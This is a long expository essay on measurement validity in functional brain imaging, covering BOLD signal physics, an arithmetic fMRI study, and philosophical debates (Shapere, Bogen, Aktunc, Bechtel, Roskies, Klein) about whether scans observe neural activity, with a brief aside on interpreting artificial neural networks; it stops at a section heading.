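# Measurement validity in functional brain imaging and in the interpretation of artificial neural networks

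## What functional brain imaging records, and what is in dispute

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygenation throughout the brain while a person lies in a scanner, usually doing a task. Psychologists and neuroscientists use it to find which parts of the brain are involved in seeing, remembering or calculating, and surgeons use it before an operation to locate tissue that a patient needs for speech or movement. Most studies record the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, which depends on how much of the haemoglobin has given up its oxygen. The familiar pictures of grey brains with coloured patches come from statistical analysis of that signal.

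Nineteenth-century neurologists such as Broca and Wernicke recorded how a patient's speech was impaired and, after the patient died, looked for the damaged brain tissue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, arguments from imaging appear to have the same logical form as these arguments from damage, but researchers don't have to wait for an autopsy. However, an autopsy exposes the damaged tissue itself, while a scan records a magnetic effect of a change in the blood, which is itself an effect of neural activity.

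### How the scanner gets a signal from blood

The signal comes from the hydrogen nuclei in water. Each nucleus is a single proton, which behaves like a tiny magnet. In the scanner's field, slightly more protons line up with the field than against it, which gives the tissue a small net magnetisation. The protons also wobble (precess) around the direction of the field at a rate proportional to its strength. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives the rate as 42.577 million turns a second at one tesla, so it is about 128 million in a three-tesla research scanner.

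A short radio pulse at that frequency tips the magnetisation out of alignment. For a moment the protons precess in step and together emit a radio signal, and coils around the head detect it. To locate the source of the signal, the scanner makes its field slightly stronger in some places than in others, so that protons in different positions emit at different frequencies. Software converts the signal into a grid of voxels, the smallest volumes that have their own value. Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *From 'blobs' to mental states*, says that voxels are usually about three millimetres across.

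The signal soon fades because the protons fall out of step, and Heeger's *Perception Lecture Notes* explains how blood affects this fading. Where the field is uneven, hydrogen atoms experience slightly different field strengths, so their emissions drift apart and cancel, and that spot in the image is darker. Haemoglobin without oxygen (deoxyhaemoglobin) is weakly magnetic and makes the field around it uneven, while haemoglobin carrying oxygen does not. Less deoxyhaemoglobin therefore means slower fading and a brighter image. Linus Pauling and Charles Coryell discovered the magnetic difference in 1936. *Clustering Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Time Series in Glioblastoma Characterization* recounts that in 1990 Ogawa and colleagues used it to map blood flow in rodents' brains by lowering the oxygen in the air the animals breathed.

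One might expect hard-working tissue to look dark, since active neurons use more oxygen. It may do so briefly, in what physiologists call the initial dip. Within about two seconds, however, local blood flow rises by much more than the extra demand. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, give typical figures: cerebral blood flow (CBF) goes up by 30 to 50%, and the rate at which the tissue consumes oxygen (CMRO2) by only 10 to 15%. A relation known as Fick's principle connects the two:

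CMRO2 = OEF × CBF × CaO2

Here OEF, the oxygen extraction fraction, is the share of the arriving oxygen that the tissue takes from the blood, and CaO2 is the oxygen content of arterial blood, which stays about the same. If flow rises by 40% and oxygen use by 12%, the extraction fraction must change by a factor of 1.12/1.40, or 0.8. Tissue that was taking 40% of the oxygen now takes 32%. Although the tissue uses more oxygen than before, the blood leaving it contains less deoxyhaemoglobin, so the image brightens. It is still unclear why the brain oversupplies itself (Howarth, Mishra and Hall, 2020, *More than just summed neuronal activity*). One possibility they raise is that oxygen needs a steep gradient between vessel and tissue to reach the cells.

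According to Koc and colleagues, the signal peaks four to six seconds after the neurons become active and returns to baseline at 12 to 20 seconds, with an undershoot that can last beyond 30 seconds. Researchers call this curve the haemodynamic response function. Roskies (2007) remarks in *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?* that the mental task of interest is usually over well before the signal has visibly changed.

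### One experiment, from raw signal to coloured map

Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned forty healthy adults while they did mental arithmetic and, for comparison, an easy task with letters. In the arithmetic task, participants saw a row such as 33 38 48 ? and picked the missing number from three options. The gaps between the numbers are 5, 10 and then 15, so the answer is 63. In the letter task, participants saw a row of random letters and pressed a button to indicate whether the first was a vowel. Both tasks involve looking at a row of symbols and pressing a button with the right hand, so subtracting the letter signal from the arithmetic signal should remove what looking and pressing contribute.

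Each task ran in four 30-second blocks, in random order. The scanner took a complete picture of the brain every 1.2 seconds, which gave 25 readings per block and 100 per task for each voxel, one of the many thousands of small cubes that make up the picture. These readings are brightness values, and no map has been made from them at this stage.

Software then corrected the series for head movement and image distortion, aligned them with a detailed anatomical scan, and warped each brain to a standard template so that the same coordinates marked roughly the same place in all forty brains. Epp and colleagues excluded the cerebellum, voxels unlikely to be grey matter, and voxels with a persistently poor signal, most of which were near the base of the frontal and temporal lobes. For the remaining voxels, they calculated the percentage change from the letter task. A statistical method called partial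 least squares found the pattern across the brain that best separated the two tasks, and repeated resampling showed how stable each voxel's contribution to that pattern was. They kept voxels that passed a threshold roughly equivalent to p < 0.05 and lay in clusters of more than thirty, and coloured them red where the signal was higher during arithmetic and blue where it was lower.

The colours represent small changes in the signal. On average, it rose by 0.37% in the red regions and fell by 0.26% in the blue regions. The scanner measured the signal 30 milliseconds after each pulse. Under an approximation that Epp and colleagues use, and with their average values for grey matter, a 0.37% rise means that the part of the signal's fading due mainly to deoxyhaemoglobin had slowed by a little over 2%.

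Most laboratories reach the map by another route, the general linear model, which *Scalable and Adaptive Spatiotemporal Modeling for Task-Based fMRI Analysis* describes as the standard framework for nearly three decades. For each voxel separately, the analyst writes the signal over time as

y(t) = β₁(s₁ ∗ h)(t) + β₂(s₂ ∗ h)(t) + ε(t)

The function s₁ is 1 during arithmetic and 0 otherwise, and s₂ does the same for letters. Each is convolved (∗) with the assumed haemodynamic response h, so the predicted signal has a delayed, rounded rise instead of a sudden step. The weights β₁ and β₂ are the values that best fit the recorded signal, and ε is noise. The analyst divides the difference β₁ − β₂ by its standard error and colours the voxel if the result passes a threshold. With tens of thousands of voxels to test, some will pass by chance unless the threshold accounts for the number of tests.

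Either way, a patch of "activation" is a statistically detected rise in signal relative to something else, and its colour usually shows how strong the evidence for that rise is. Roskies stresses that the same recordings of a main task can yield very different images depending on which other task the analyst subtracts. A viewer cannot tell from the finished image which task that was. The arithmetic study provides a mild example, because most participants also lay at rest for some blocks, and the changes during arithmetic were larger when compared with rest than with letters.

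### The chain from signal to mental process

To draw a conclusion about calculation from the map, a researcher has to infer blood oxygenation from the magnetic signal, blood flow and oxygen use from blood oxygenation, neural activity from those, and a mental process from neural activity. Each inference depends on its own assumption. Gomez-Lavin quotes an early version of this chain from the psychologist William Uttal, who wrote in 2001 of "a logical chain of correlations" from brain activity through glucose, oxygen demand and blood flow to the image. Uttal's wording leaves out the oversupply of blood, without which more neural activity would darken the image.

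Inferring blood oxygenation from the magnetic signal assumes that the signal's fading changed because the oxygenation of the blood changed. Head movement also alters the fading, especially near the air-filled sinuses, where the field is already uneven. The fading also depends on the volume of blood in the voxel, the blood's haemoglobin concentration and, as Howarth and colleagues point out, the angle of the vessels to the scanner's field.

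Blood oxygenation depends on two unknowns, blood flow and oxygen use, so measuring it alone does not determine either one. Researchers therefore assume that flow always changes in the same direction as oxygen use and by a larger percentage. Studies with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive tracer, found that flow changed about two to four times as much as oxygen use in the brain's sensory areas. If the assumption holds throughout the brain, a rise in the oxygenation signal means that the tissue used more oxygen, and a fall means that it used less. But if flow in some area rose by a smaller percentage than oxygen use, the signal there would fall even though the tissue was using more oxygen. Epp and colleagues designed their experiment to test this assumption.

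Inferring neural activity from blood measurements relies on neurovascular coupling, the mechanism by which neural activity changes local blood flow. Researchers usually assume that this mechanism works in much the same way in every brain region and every healthy person. They also usually treat "neural activity" as one kind of thing, often the summed activity of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire. Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, also use energy and affect blood vessels. Gomez-Lavin cites the neuroscientist Krish Singh, who calls neural activity "a rather poorly specified and ultimately meaningless term".

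The last step is the inference to a mental process. Both the practice of subtracting one task from another and the assumption behind it go back to the nineteenth-century physiologist Donders. The assumption, called pure insertion, is that one can add a mental step to a task without altering the other steps. In the arithmetic study, calculation would have to be the only relevant difference between the two tasks, but they also differ in effort, in how much a person must keep in mind, and in having three answers to choose from. The inference also assumes that a region whose signal rises is doing some of the calculating. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, asks whether activation shows that an area "is truly involved in the task at hand", since slow chemical signals linked to arousal and attention can also drive the blood response.

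### What is in dispute

Few people in the debate deny that the chain exists, but they disagree about which of its links researchers observe, which have to be inferred, and whether the difference limits what anyone may conclude. The disagreement is partly about terminology. In the strict sense, an observation is something a person can establish by looking, without relying on a hypothesis about what caused the thing seen. In a looser sense, observations include what an instrument registers, as long as its workings are understood well enough to take for granted. A proxy is a quantity measured in place of another, on the assumption that the two vary together. A result is theory-laden if producing or understanding it depends on accepting some theory.

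Under the strict usage, very little in fMRI is observation. Roskies holds that the scanner directly measures how fast the protons in water fall out of step, and that even the presence of brain activity is inferred from this, using a general theory of how neurons, metabolism and blood flow are related. *Intrinsic signal changes accompanying sensory stimulation* (1992), an early demonstration of the technique, was already cautious, describing the signal changes only as "consistent with the idea" that neural activation increases blood flow and the oxygenation of venous blood.

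An indirect measure can still be a good one. A mercury thermometer registers the length of a column of metal, and people accept that it measures temperature. The quality of the measurement depends more on how closely each step tracks the one before it, and on whether a user would notice if it stopped doing so. In measurement theory, reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and validity is the degree to which it reflects what its users say it measures. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, changes in breathing can raise the carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens vessels across the brain. If people's breathing always changed in this way while they did sums, the scanner would record much the same rise in signal every time, but that part of the map would reflect breathing rather than calculation.

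How much a weak link matters also depends on the conclusion. A surgeon wants to know which tissue the patient cannot safely lose, and can sometimes check the map by stimulating the cortex directly. A psychologist asking whether two kinds of reasoning draw on the same mental process needs every link to hold, especially the last. Better scanners may not help with the psychologist's inference. Logothetis argues that the main limits of fMRI come from how the brain's circuits are organised, and that more powerful machines are unlikely to overcome them.

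The question also arises for artificial neural networks, because a researcher can read every activation (here, the number a unit computes for a given input) exactly but must still infer what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a network that Lehky and Sejnowski trained in 1988 to work out the shape of objects from their shading. Units in the network responded most strongly to edges, although detecting edges did not appear to be their function.

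Four positions have formed around these questions:

- Brain imaging is observation through an instrument, and a long causal chain is no more of an obstacle to it than to a telescope.
- Brain images are proxies far removed from neural activity, and people who treat them as pictures of the brain at work will overrate them as evidence.
- Brain images cannot decide between theories of the mind, because knowing where something happens in the brain does not reveal which mental process it is.
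- Imaging is measurement like any other, and researchers have to build up its validity for each use by testing the assumptions on which that use depends.

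## The view that brain imaging is observation through an instrument

Physicists and astronomers often say that they observe things nobody can see. Nola (1986) collected examples in *Observation and Growth in Scientific Knowledge*. The first paper on pulsars was titled "Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source", although the astronomers looked at pen traces on thousands of feet of chart paper. Robert Millikan, who studied electrons by watching charged oil drops rise and fall in an electric field, told his Nobel audience that anyone who had seen the experiment had "literally seen the electron".

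Some philosophers extend this usage to medical scanners. Semczyszyn (2010), in *Signal into vision*, treats imaging as perception aided by instruments, with fMRI as one of three case studies. A long chain of causes does not rule this out. Mosterín, in *Technology-Mediated Observation*, points out that watching television involves a long series of signal conversions, and people still say they watched the match.

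### Shapere's criterion

In *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy*, the philosopher Dudley Shapere (1982) tried to state when such talk is justified. He examined an experiment that detected neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, coming from the centre of the sun. A photon produced there bounces around for about 10,000 years before it reaches the surface, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *the particle sleuths*, or up to ten million years, according to the Caltech magazine Engineering and Science. By then it carries little information about the reactions that produced it. Neutrinos come straight out and reach the earth in about eight minutes. Physicists said that by catching them they were observing the sun's core, and Shapere thought this made perfect sense.

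On Shapere's criterion, someone directly observes a thing if information travels from it to a suitable receptor without interference. This is a sufficient condition, so other things may count as observation too. The receptor need not be an eye. To apply the criterion, a scientist needs theories of the source, of how the information travels, and of the receptor. Shapere accepted that what counts as an observation therefore changes as physics does.

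Nola explains the role of these theories with a petrol gauge. A driver who sees the needle at zero can be said to see that the tank is empty, even without knowing how the float and the circuit work. But a needle at zero must actually mean an empty tank in the circumstances. For a complicated detector, somebody has to establish the equivalent link with a good deal of physics, and any doubt about that physics is also a doubt about the observation.

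In *Shapere on Observation*, Linden objects that Shapere's criterion is all or nothing, while Shapere's examples differ by degree. Linden argues that the only plausible basis for preferring neutrinos to light is how much the information changes on the way. Linden adds that even a criterion rebuilt on this basis is not sufficient for observation.

Solar neutrinos turned out to be a less clear example than they seemed in 1982. Detectors kept finding about a third of the expected number, and in 2001 and 2002 the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada showed that the rest had changed into types that the original detector could not register. The detector had been responding to the sun's core, but anyone who took its count as a measure of the core's output would have been wrong by a factor of three. Physicists noticed the problem because they had independently predicted the count.

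### The criterion applied to the scanner

To apply the criterion to fMRI, one must first decide what is being observed. Pessoa (2019), in *A Causal-Pluralist Metatheory of Observation*, argues that it can be any stage of the causal chain, depending on what the observer attends to. Someone watching a lunar eclipse can observe the moon or, by attending to its red tint, the earth's atmosphere, which the sunlight has passed through. In fMRI, the observed thing could be the protons, the blood, the neurons or the mental process.

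The protons fit the criterion well. They emit radio waves that pass through the skull, and the coils around the head are receptors built for that frequency. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science*, by the philosopher Jim Bogen, suggests that if we observe anything with fMRI, the radio signals are better candidates than blood oxygen or neuronal activity.

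Blood oxygenation affects the protons' signal, but so do head movement and other disturbances. Taken literally, Shapere's second condition, that the information travels without interference, therefore fails. But researchers know what these disturbances are, can correct for some of them, and can exclude the regions where they are worst, as Epp and colleagues did. If a small, known amount of alteration is acceptable, it is reasonable to say that researchers can use fMRI to observe changes in blood oxygenation across much of the cortex.

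Neurons are harder to observe through an instrument than a source of neutrinos is. Neutrinos pass freely through space, but the blood signal depends on the vessels as well as on the neurons they respond to. The slow response blurs the timing of the firing, and different mixtures of excitatory and inhibitory activity can produce the same rise in signal. In this respect the blood signal is more like sunlight than like neutrinos. It keeps some of the information that researchers want, because blood flow changes close to the active tissue and within a few seconds. It might therefore show that activity in a patch of cortex changed, but not which neurons fired or in what order. Even detecting the change in activity depends on blood flow and oxygen use changing together in the way that researchers usually assume.

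For mental processes, one of the three theories is missing. Physicists had a theory of the reactions in the sun that let them calculate how many neutrinos to expect and at what energies. No comparable theory of mental arithmetic predicts which neurons should be active, how strongly and for how long. Without one, nobody can say what information mental arithmetic sends out or whether it reaches the instrument intact.

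### Data and phenomena

A defender of brain imaging could give up the word "observation" without losing much. Bogen thinks that fMRI differs so much from looking, photographing or reading a thermometer that it is "uninformative to call it observation at all". Scientists mostly talk about data, and he recommends that philosophers do the same and ask which questions the data can be used to answer, and how credibly. Neurophysiology has long relied on data of this kind. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz measured how fast an impulse travels along a nerve. The travel time was far too short for anyone to perceive, so he calculated it from how far an electric current deflected a needle, assuming that the deflection was proportional to how long the current flowed. He called this an artificial method of observation.

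Bogen and James Woodward had already separated data from phenomena in *Saving the Phenomena* (1988). Data are the records a particular experiment produces, such as thermometer readings. A phenomenon is a stable feature of the world that can turn up in many experiments, such as the melting point of lead. Researchers infer the melting point from readings that vary with the thermometer, the sample and the person taking them. A theory of metals can explain the melting point, but not why one reading was a little higher than the next. On this account a phenomenon need not be observable, but the inference to it from the data must be reliable.

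In the arithmetic study, the data are the brightness readings for each voxel. A theory of the brain doesn't have to explain why one reading was slightly low, since the participant may have swallowed. One phenomenon the data might reveal is that blood oxygenation in certain regions rises when people calculate. Another is that those regions do the calculating. Inferring the second requires many more assumptions, so data that are reliable evidence for the first may be poor evidence for the second.

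Bogen (2002), in *Epistemological Custard Pies from Functional Brain Imaging*, argued that imaging provides valuable evidence but raises problems for both older and newer accounts of experimental evidence. His encyclopedia entry explains the problem for the older, empiricist account. Empiricists allowed theory to help in drawing conclusions from data, but for the sake of objectivity they wanted it kept out of producing the data. An fMRI map cannot meet that demand, because producing it takes extensive statistical processing based on theories about radio signals, blood and neurons.

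Bogen cites newer work, including Deborah Mayo's. On her account, data support a claim only if the test would very probably have given a different result had the claim been false. Imaging might have trouble meeting this standard. Researchers can estimate how often a scanner produces false signals by scanning an object with no brain activity. But they can't run a similar test of the claim that a region carries out a particular mental step, because nobody has a set of brains for which the right answer is already known.

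### Theories of magnetism and blood, not of the mind

In *Productive Theory-Ladenness in fMRI*, Aktunc argues that whether a brain map can test theories depends on which theories went into making it, and that the theories built into the scanner are a strength.

Aktunc contrasts this with three older ideas of theory-ladenness. In *Patterns of Discovery*, Norwood Russell Hanson asked whether Kepler and Tycho Brahe see the same thing at dawn. The same light reaches their eyes, but Kepler sees the earth turning and Tycho sees the sun rising. For Hanson, theory supplies the causal connections between the things people observe. For Pierre Duhem, it supplies the abstract and often mathematical terms in which physicists state their results. For Thomas Kuhn, scientists can make sense of a result only within the tradition in which they work. Critics of imaging mean something close to Duhem's or Kuhn's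 idea. Hardcastle and Stewart (2002), for example, argue that researchers assume from the start that separate mental processes have separate places in the brain, so finding such places cannot support the assumption.

Aktunc's own argument has five steps:

1. Researchers use magnetic and blood-flow phenomena to investigate how neural activity is related to mental activity. Physics and physiology have already established how the magnetic signal, blood flow and neural activity are connected, and other research has established connections between neural and mental activity.
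2. Engineers build the scanner using theories of magnetic resonance and blood flow.
3. With the help of statistics, the same theories allow researchers to identify and control the errors that could spoil an experiment.
4. Researchers can therefore get reliable data on how neural and mental activity are related.
5. They can therefore describe and study that relationship in terms of magnetism and blood flow.

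The theories in the second step are not about the mind, so a psychologist who uses the scanner to test a theory of memory is not assuming that theory. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, argues generally that such independence can break the circle between theory and evidence. Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, discuss an example without independence, in which someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether substances expand when heated and so relies on the hypothesis being tested. Checking the mercury thermometer against a different kind of thermometer removes this circularity.

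Doboszewski and Elder identify two situations in which theory-ladenness does harm. The first is when the assumptions make a conflicting result impossible or very unlikely. The second is when there is no independent check on the part of the procedure that relies on them. Millikan made assumptions about the electron's charge, but his experiment could still have shown that the charge had no single stable value. Imaging avoids the first problem in the same way, since the theory of magnetic resonance does not determine which part of the brain will respond to arithmetic.

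The argument depends mostly on the third step, the control of errors, which Aktunc illustrates with the strength of the magnet. The signal that a task produces is small compared with the variation caused by heartbeat, breathing and movement. A stronger magnet increases the signal roughly in proportion to the field, but it increases noise from the body with the square of the field. Aktunc concludes that above about four tesla, researchers may too often mistake noise for a real effect. This is only partly convincing, because extra noise raises the statistical threshold and so mainly hides real effects. It creates false ones when it varies in step with the task, as breathing can. Still, researchers know about the problem only because they have a theory of the instrument.

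Another of Aktunc's examples is NPAIRS, a procedure in which researchers split a data set in two, fit a statistical model to one half, use it to predict the other half, and then swap the halves. They also compare the results from the two halves. LaConte and colleagues used NPAIRS in 2003 to compare ways of preparing the data. They found that spatial smoothing, which blends each voxel with its neighbours, improved prediction and reproducibility the most, but warned that no single method is best for every experiment. NPAIRS is a good test of reliability but a weaker test of validity, because a consistent effect of breathing would show up in both halves.

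Aktunc also answers this with an argument from Ian Hacking's work on microscopes. Hacking argued that small dots in blood platelets must be real because electron microscopes and fluorescent staining, which rely on different physics, both reveal them. Likewise, early fMRI experiments found activation during visual tasks in the occipital cortex, where earlier research had located vision. It would be a strange coincidence if such different methods all produced the same artefact.

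### Instruments that people trusted before they understood them

Aktunc thinks the stronger reason to trust fMRI is that scientists understand the theories behind it. Bechtel, in *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends new instruments for almost the opposite reason, pointing out that scientists usually rely on a technique well before they have a theory of how it works.

Bechtel's most striking example is Camillo Golgi's silver nitrate stain for brain tissue. The stain was useful because it colours only a few of the neurons in a sample, so single cells can be distinguished under a microscope instead of appearing as a tangle. Anatomists relied on it even though, Bechtel writes, nobody knew a century later why it colours those neurons and not others.

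According to Bechtel, researchers decide whether to trust a new technique mainly by looking at its results. They ask whether the results are repeatable and form a definite pattern, whether they agree with results from other techniques, and whether they fit a plausible theory. In 1925 the physiologist Edgar Adrian recorded electrical activity from a nerve in a hanging frog's leg, and the signal was so irregular that it might have come from a fault in his equipment. The signal stopped when he laid the leg flat. Adrian realised that the hanging muscle was being stretched and that its sensory nerves were responding. He and Yngve Zotterman then cut the muscle down until a single nerve fibre remained, and recorded impulses that were all the same size. This clear pattern persuaded people that the impulses were real.

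Bechtel gives agreement between techniques less weight than Aktunc does. Scientists want a new instrument mostly to reveal what the old ones cannot, and they cannot use the old ones to check those findings. Researchers also often adjust a new technique until it matches an established one, so some of the agreement comes from calibration.

He says much the same about brain imaging as about the stain. When he was writing, nobody knew how active neurons increase blood flow, yet most researchers were not worried. The comparison fairly describes how scientists behave, but the two kinds of ignorance have different consequences. Anatomists who do not know why silver enters one cell rather than another still have little reason to doubt the cell's shape, which they can compare with what other methods reveal. But the meaning of a brighter voxel is in doubt if researchers do not know how neurons control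 blood flow.

The two defences are also in tension. Bechtel attributes researchers' confidence in the blood signal largely to the many clear results they have been able to build into models of cognition. If he is right, the case for trusting the scanner depends partly on theories of the mind, and the scanner is less independent of them than Aktunc suggests.

### Whether the independence extends to the mind

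A critic can accept this account of magnets and blood and still object that it covers only the early part of the chain. Researchers rely on psychology, not the physics of the scanner, to judge whether a task involves remembering or just understanding a sentence. Aktunc concedes in a footnote that findings from cognitive psychology played a major role in designing the tasks, and leaves the issue for other work. Bechtel, though sympathetic to imaging, thinks most of the difficulties in interpreting it lie in connecting it to cognition.

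Both discuss the same test case, a model of memory called HERA (hemispheric encoding/retrieval asymmetry). Endel Tulving and colleagues proposed it in 1994 based on PET scans. In one experiment, people saw words and did one of two tasks: deciding whether each word contained the letter a, or deciding whether it named a living thing. The second task led to better memory for the words and produced more blood flow in the left prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In another experiment, people heard sentences that were either new or familiar from the day before, and the familiar ones produced more blood flow in the right prefrontal cortex. Tulving and colleagues concluded that the left side is more involved in storing personal memories (encoding) and the right side in recalling them (retrieval).

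Aktunc treats HERA as an example of what imaging can do without a large-scale theory of the mind. Even if psychologists one day abandon the idea of a separate memory for personal experiences, they will still have to explain why these tasks produced these patterns of blood flow.

The model's later history only partly supports this. When other researchers used pictures or unfamiliar faces instead of words, they found right-sided activation during encoding. In 2003 Habib, Nyberg and Tulving restated the model as two conditions, where Enc L, for example, is the activation in a left prefrontal region during encoding:

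(Enc L − Ret L) > (Enc R − Ret R)

(Ret R − Enc R) > (Ret L − Enc L)

Aktunc describes the new version as stricter and more precise, but its two conditions are algebraically the same, since both reduce to Enc L + Ret R > Enc R + Ret L. They can also hold when the left side is more active in both tasks, for example if the left region scores 5 for encoding and 4 for retrieval, and the right region scores 1 and 2. The 1994 version would not allow this, because it holds that the right side is more involved in retrieval than the left.

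The more fundamental dispute was over how to interpret the blood flow. The left-sided areas overlapped with areas that other researchers had linked to processing word meanings. Deciding whether a word names a living thing requires thinking about its meaning, so the scans may have picked up comprehension, with better memory as a by-product. Roskies raised this possibility in the journal issue that carried the original studies. Measuring blood flow more accurately could not have settled the question, because both interpretations predict the same blood flow in that task.

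Aktunc can reply that the finding holds as a statement about particular tasks, whatever psychologists call the processes involved. That is true, but a statement about blood flow during two word tasks is a modest result for researchers who wanted to learn about memory. A better reply is that using psychology to design a task does not guarantee the result. The experiments with pictures and faces went against HERA as first stated, so the assumptions behind the tasks had not ruled out results against it. By the first of Doboszewski and Elder's tests, the circle that Hardcastle and Stewart describe is therefore not closed.

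The second test, an independent check, is harder to pass. Bechtel notes that little evidence showed that damage to these prefrontal areas impaired either encoding or retrieval of personal memories, so HERA rested on imaging alone. He contrasts HERA with a 1991 PET study by Haxby and colleagues, which indicated that the human brain processes an object's identity and location along separate pathways. Experiments on monkeys with brain damage had already pointed to the same division, which also fitted a developing theory of vision. That made the result much safer than HERA but less novel, since its main contribution was to show that people resemble monkeys in this respect.

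## The view that brain images are proxies far removed from neural activity

Roskies is concerned with how people interpret brain images, and she does not dispute the physics of the scanner. She assumes that non-specialists see a brain image as a kind of photograph of the brain at work and trust it accordingly. She supports this assumption only with "informal inquiry" and leaves others to test it. The rest of her argument compares brain images with photographs, and it holds regardless of how many people confuse the two.

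### What makes a photograph good evidence

A prosecutor would rather show a jury a photograph of the suspect committing the crime than a painting of the same scene, even if the two looked identical. The photograph's extra weight as evidence must therefore come from how cameras produce pictures. Drawing on the philosophers Kendall Walton, Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin, Roskies considers three features of photographs. A photograph shares visible properties with its subject. It depends on the subject causally and counterfactually, so a different scene would have produced a different picture. And it does not depend on what the photographer believes about the scene.

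A photograph of a red door contains a red, door-shaped patch, and Walton says that we see through such a photograph to the object. Nobody can see through a brain image in this way, because neural activity has no colour or brightness for the image to share. Software adds the colours afterwards. The image does preserve position and extent, so a patch at the back of the picture stands for tissue at the back of the head. Roskies thinks this indirect view of where things happen can be exceptionally useful.

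The second feature has limits even for photographs. A wax double could replace the suspect without changing the picture, and so could a different pattern on the back of the suspect's coat. But people have a good idea of what these limits are. A brain image also depends on its subject, and if the neurons had behaved differently enough, the image would have been different. What researchers lack is a clear account of which differences would have left it the same. Roskies takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske the principle that to know what information a signal carries, one must know which states of affairs could have produced it. According to her, a rise in the blood signal could reflect any of these:

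- a few neurons firing much more, or many neurons firing slightly more
- input that is too weak to make the neurons fire
- excitation and inhibition increasing together
- input from other areas that adjusts how the local neurons respond
- neurons firing more in step with one another, at the same average rate

The differences matter to a theory of mental arithmetic. If the input to a region is too weak to make its neurons fire, the region passes little on, so it is probably not supplying the answer. The source of the signal is also somewhat uncertain, because a vein can carry the change in oxygenation away from the active tissue. Roskies considers this the smaller problem, since careful analysis can rule out many such errors.

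On the third feature, Roskies grants that the operator's beliefs do not alter a scan once the settings are fixed, just as a photographer's beliefs do not alter a photograph. But people can also understand most photographs without knowing what the photographer believed. She calls such images belief-transparent, and calls an image belief-opaque if viewers need information that it does not contain. Brain images are belief-opaque because an experimenter chooses the tasks using a theory of the mental steps involved, and viewers can see neither the theory nor the tasks in the image. Very different tasks can even produce similar images if the experimenter picks suitable comparison tasks.

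Averaging also obscures how an image was made. An image might summarise one person's brain over many minutes or, as in the arithmetic study, forty brains that software has warped to a common shape, and viewers cannot easily tell which because the two look alike. Roskies compares this to a photograph that combines several exposures with no visible trace. The choice of statistical test can also change the image noticeably, and viewers cannot see which test the researchers used.

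This kind of opacity is common in science. A bar chart does not show how its author collected the numbers, and readers know to look for a caption. Downes (2012), in *How Much Work Do Scientific Images Do?*, suggests that heavily processed images are better understood as playing a role similar to that of graphs, which present relations between data points. An fMRI map fits this description well, but it is shaped like a brain, and people are used to reading brain-shaped images as pictures of a brain.

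### Actual and apparent distance

In 2008 Roskies introduced the term "inferential distance" for the number and uncertainty of the steps between a result and what it is taken to show. Downes describes it as a scale. A birdwatcher's snapshot is close to its subject, while an fMRI image is far from the neural activity it is taken to show, because it combines thousands of slices and depends on a great deal of statistics.

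Aktunc reports that Roskies sees the problem as a mismatch between an image's actual and apparent distance from neural activity. Suppose a researcher publishes the same results as a map and as a table of numbers. They are equally far from the neurons, but the table looks technical and remote, while the map looks easy for anyone to understand. The map can therefore mislead people even if it contains no errors.

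This could matter in court, where jurors are the kind of viewers Roskies has in mind and their reading of an image can affect a verdict. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), lawyers have tried to introduce neuropsychological and neuroimaging evidence steadily more often since 2008. In May 2010, parties in two cases offered brain images as evidence of honesty.

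Roskies thinks that most neuroscientists who know the technique will not make this mistake. Burock (2009), in *Over-Interpreting Functional Neuroimages*, replies that experts over-interpret images too. One of his examples is a 2007 study in which researchers scanned undecided voters as they looked at American presidential candidates and concluded that "emotions about Hillary Clinton are mixed". Other fMRI researchers objected strongly. But the researchers who ran the study presumably knew how their images were produced, so they are unlikely to have mistaken them for photographs. They erred by inferring feelings from the location of a signal, which a viewer could do just as easily from a table of results. Roskies's comparison with photographs therefore explains only some of the over-interpretation.

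Roskies also limits her own claim, writing that imaging data is, within its limits, "a reliable indicator of brain activity". Animal studies and human PET studies have found that blood flow increases in proportion to neural activity in many regions. A statistically significant signal therefore justifies concluding that blood flow changed in that place, and usually that neural activity did too. In *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships* (2009), she defended imaging against the psychologist Max Coltheart, who doubts that it can reveal anything interesting about the mind. She is more doubtful about assigning functions to regions, and in a 2025 talk, *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology*, she argued that even reasoning from a task to the regions that serve it is harder than researchers recognise.

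### Klein on what the colours show

The philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2010 that brain images are poor evidence about what brain regions do, even if every coloured patch marks a real change. The images show where a statistical test gave a significant result. Gomez-Lavin quotes Klein's remark that they "are not maps of activation per se".

The usual test starts from the null hypothesis that the true difference between the two tasks is exactly zero. If the data would be very surprising under that hypothesis, the analyst rejects it and colours the voxel. FMRIB's *Inference* (2026), a set of teaching slides from Oxford, still describes the goal as finding out whether, for example, a mean differs from zero.

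Klein objects that in the brain the answer is almost always yes. He calls the brain a causally dense system, meaning roughly that activity in any region affects activity in every other, though usually only slightly. In an online discussion of *Significance Testing in Neuroimagery* (2012), Machery's reply to his paper, Klein wrote that anyone who denies causal density has to believe that a change in one region does not change some other regions "even one little bit". If he is right, the true difference between arithmetic and the letter task is not exactly zero even in regions that do no calculating, and with enough data the test will give a significant result there too. A researcher should then expect a significant result whether or not a region has the function in question, so getting one is no evidence that it does.

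The philosopher Richard Scheines pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Causal connections alone do not guarantee a change, because influences along two routes might cancel out if the connections have the right strengths. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, though, and Machery thinks the correction makes little difference to the argument.

### How a larger sample colours a negligible effect

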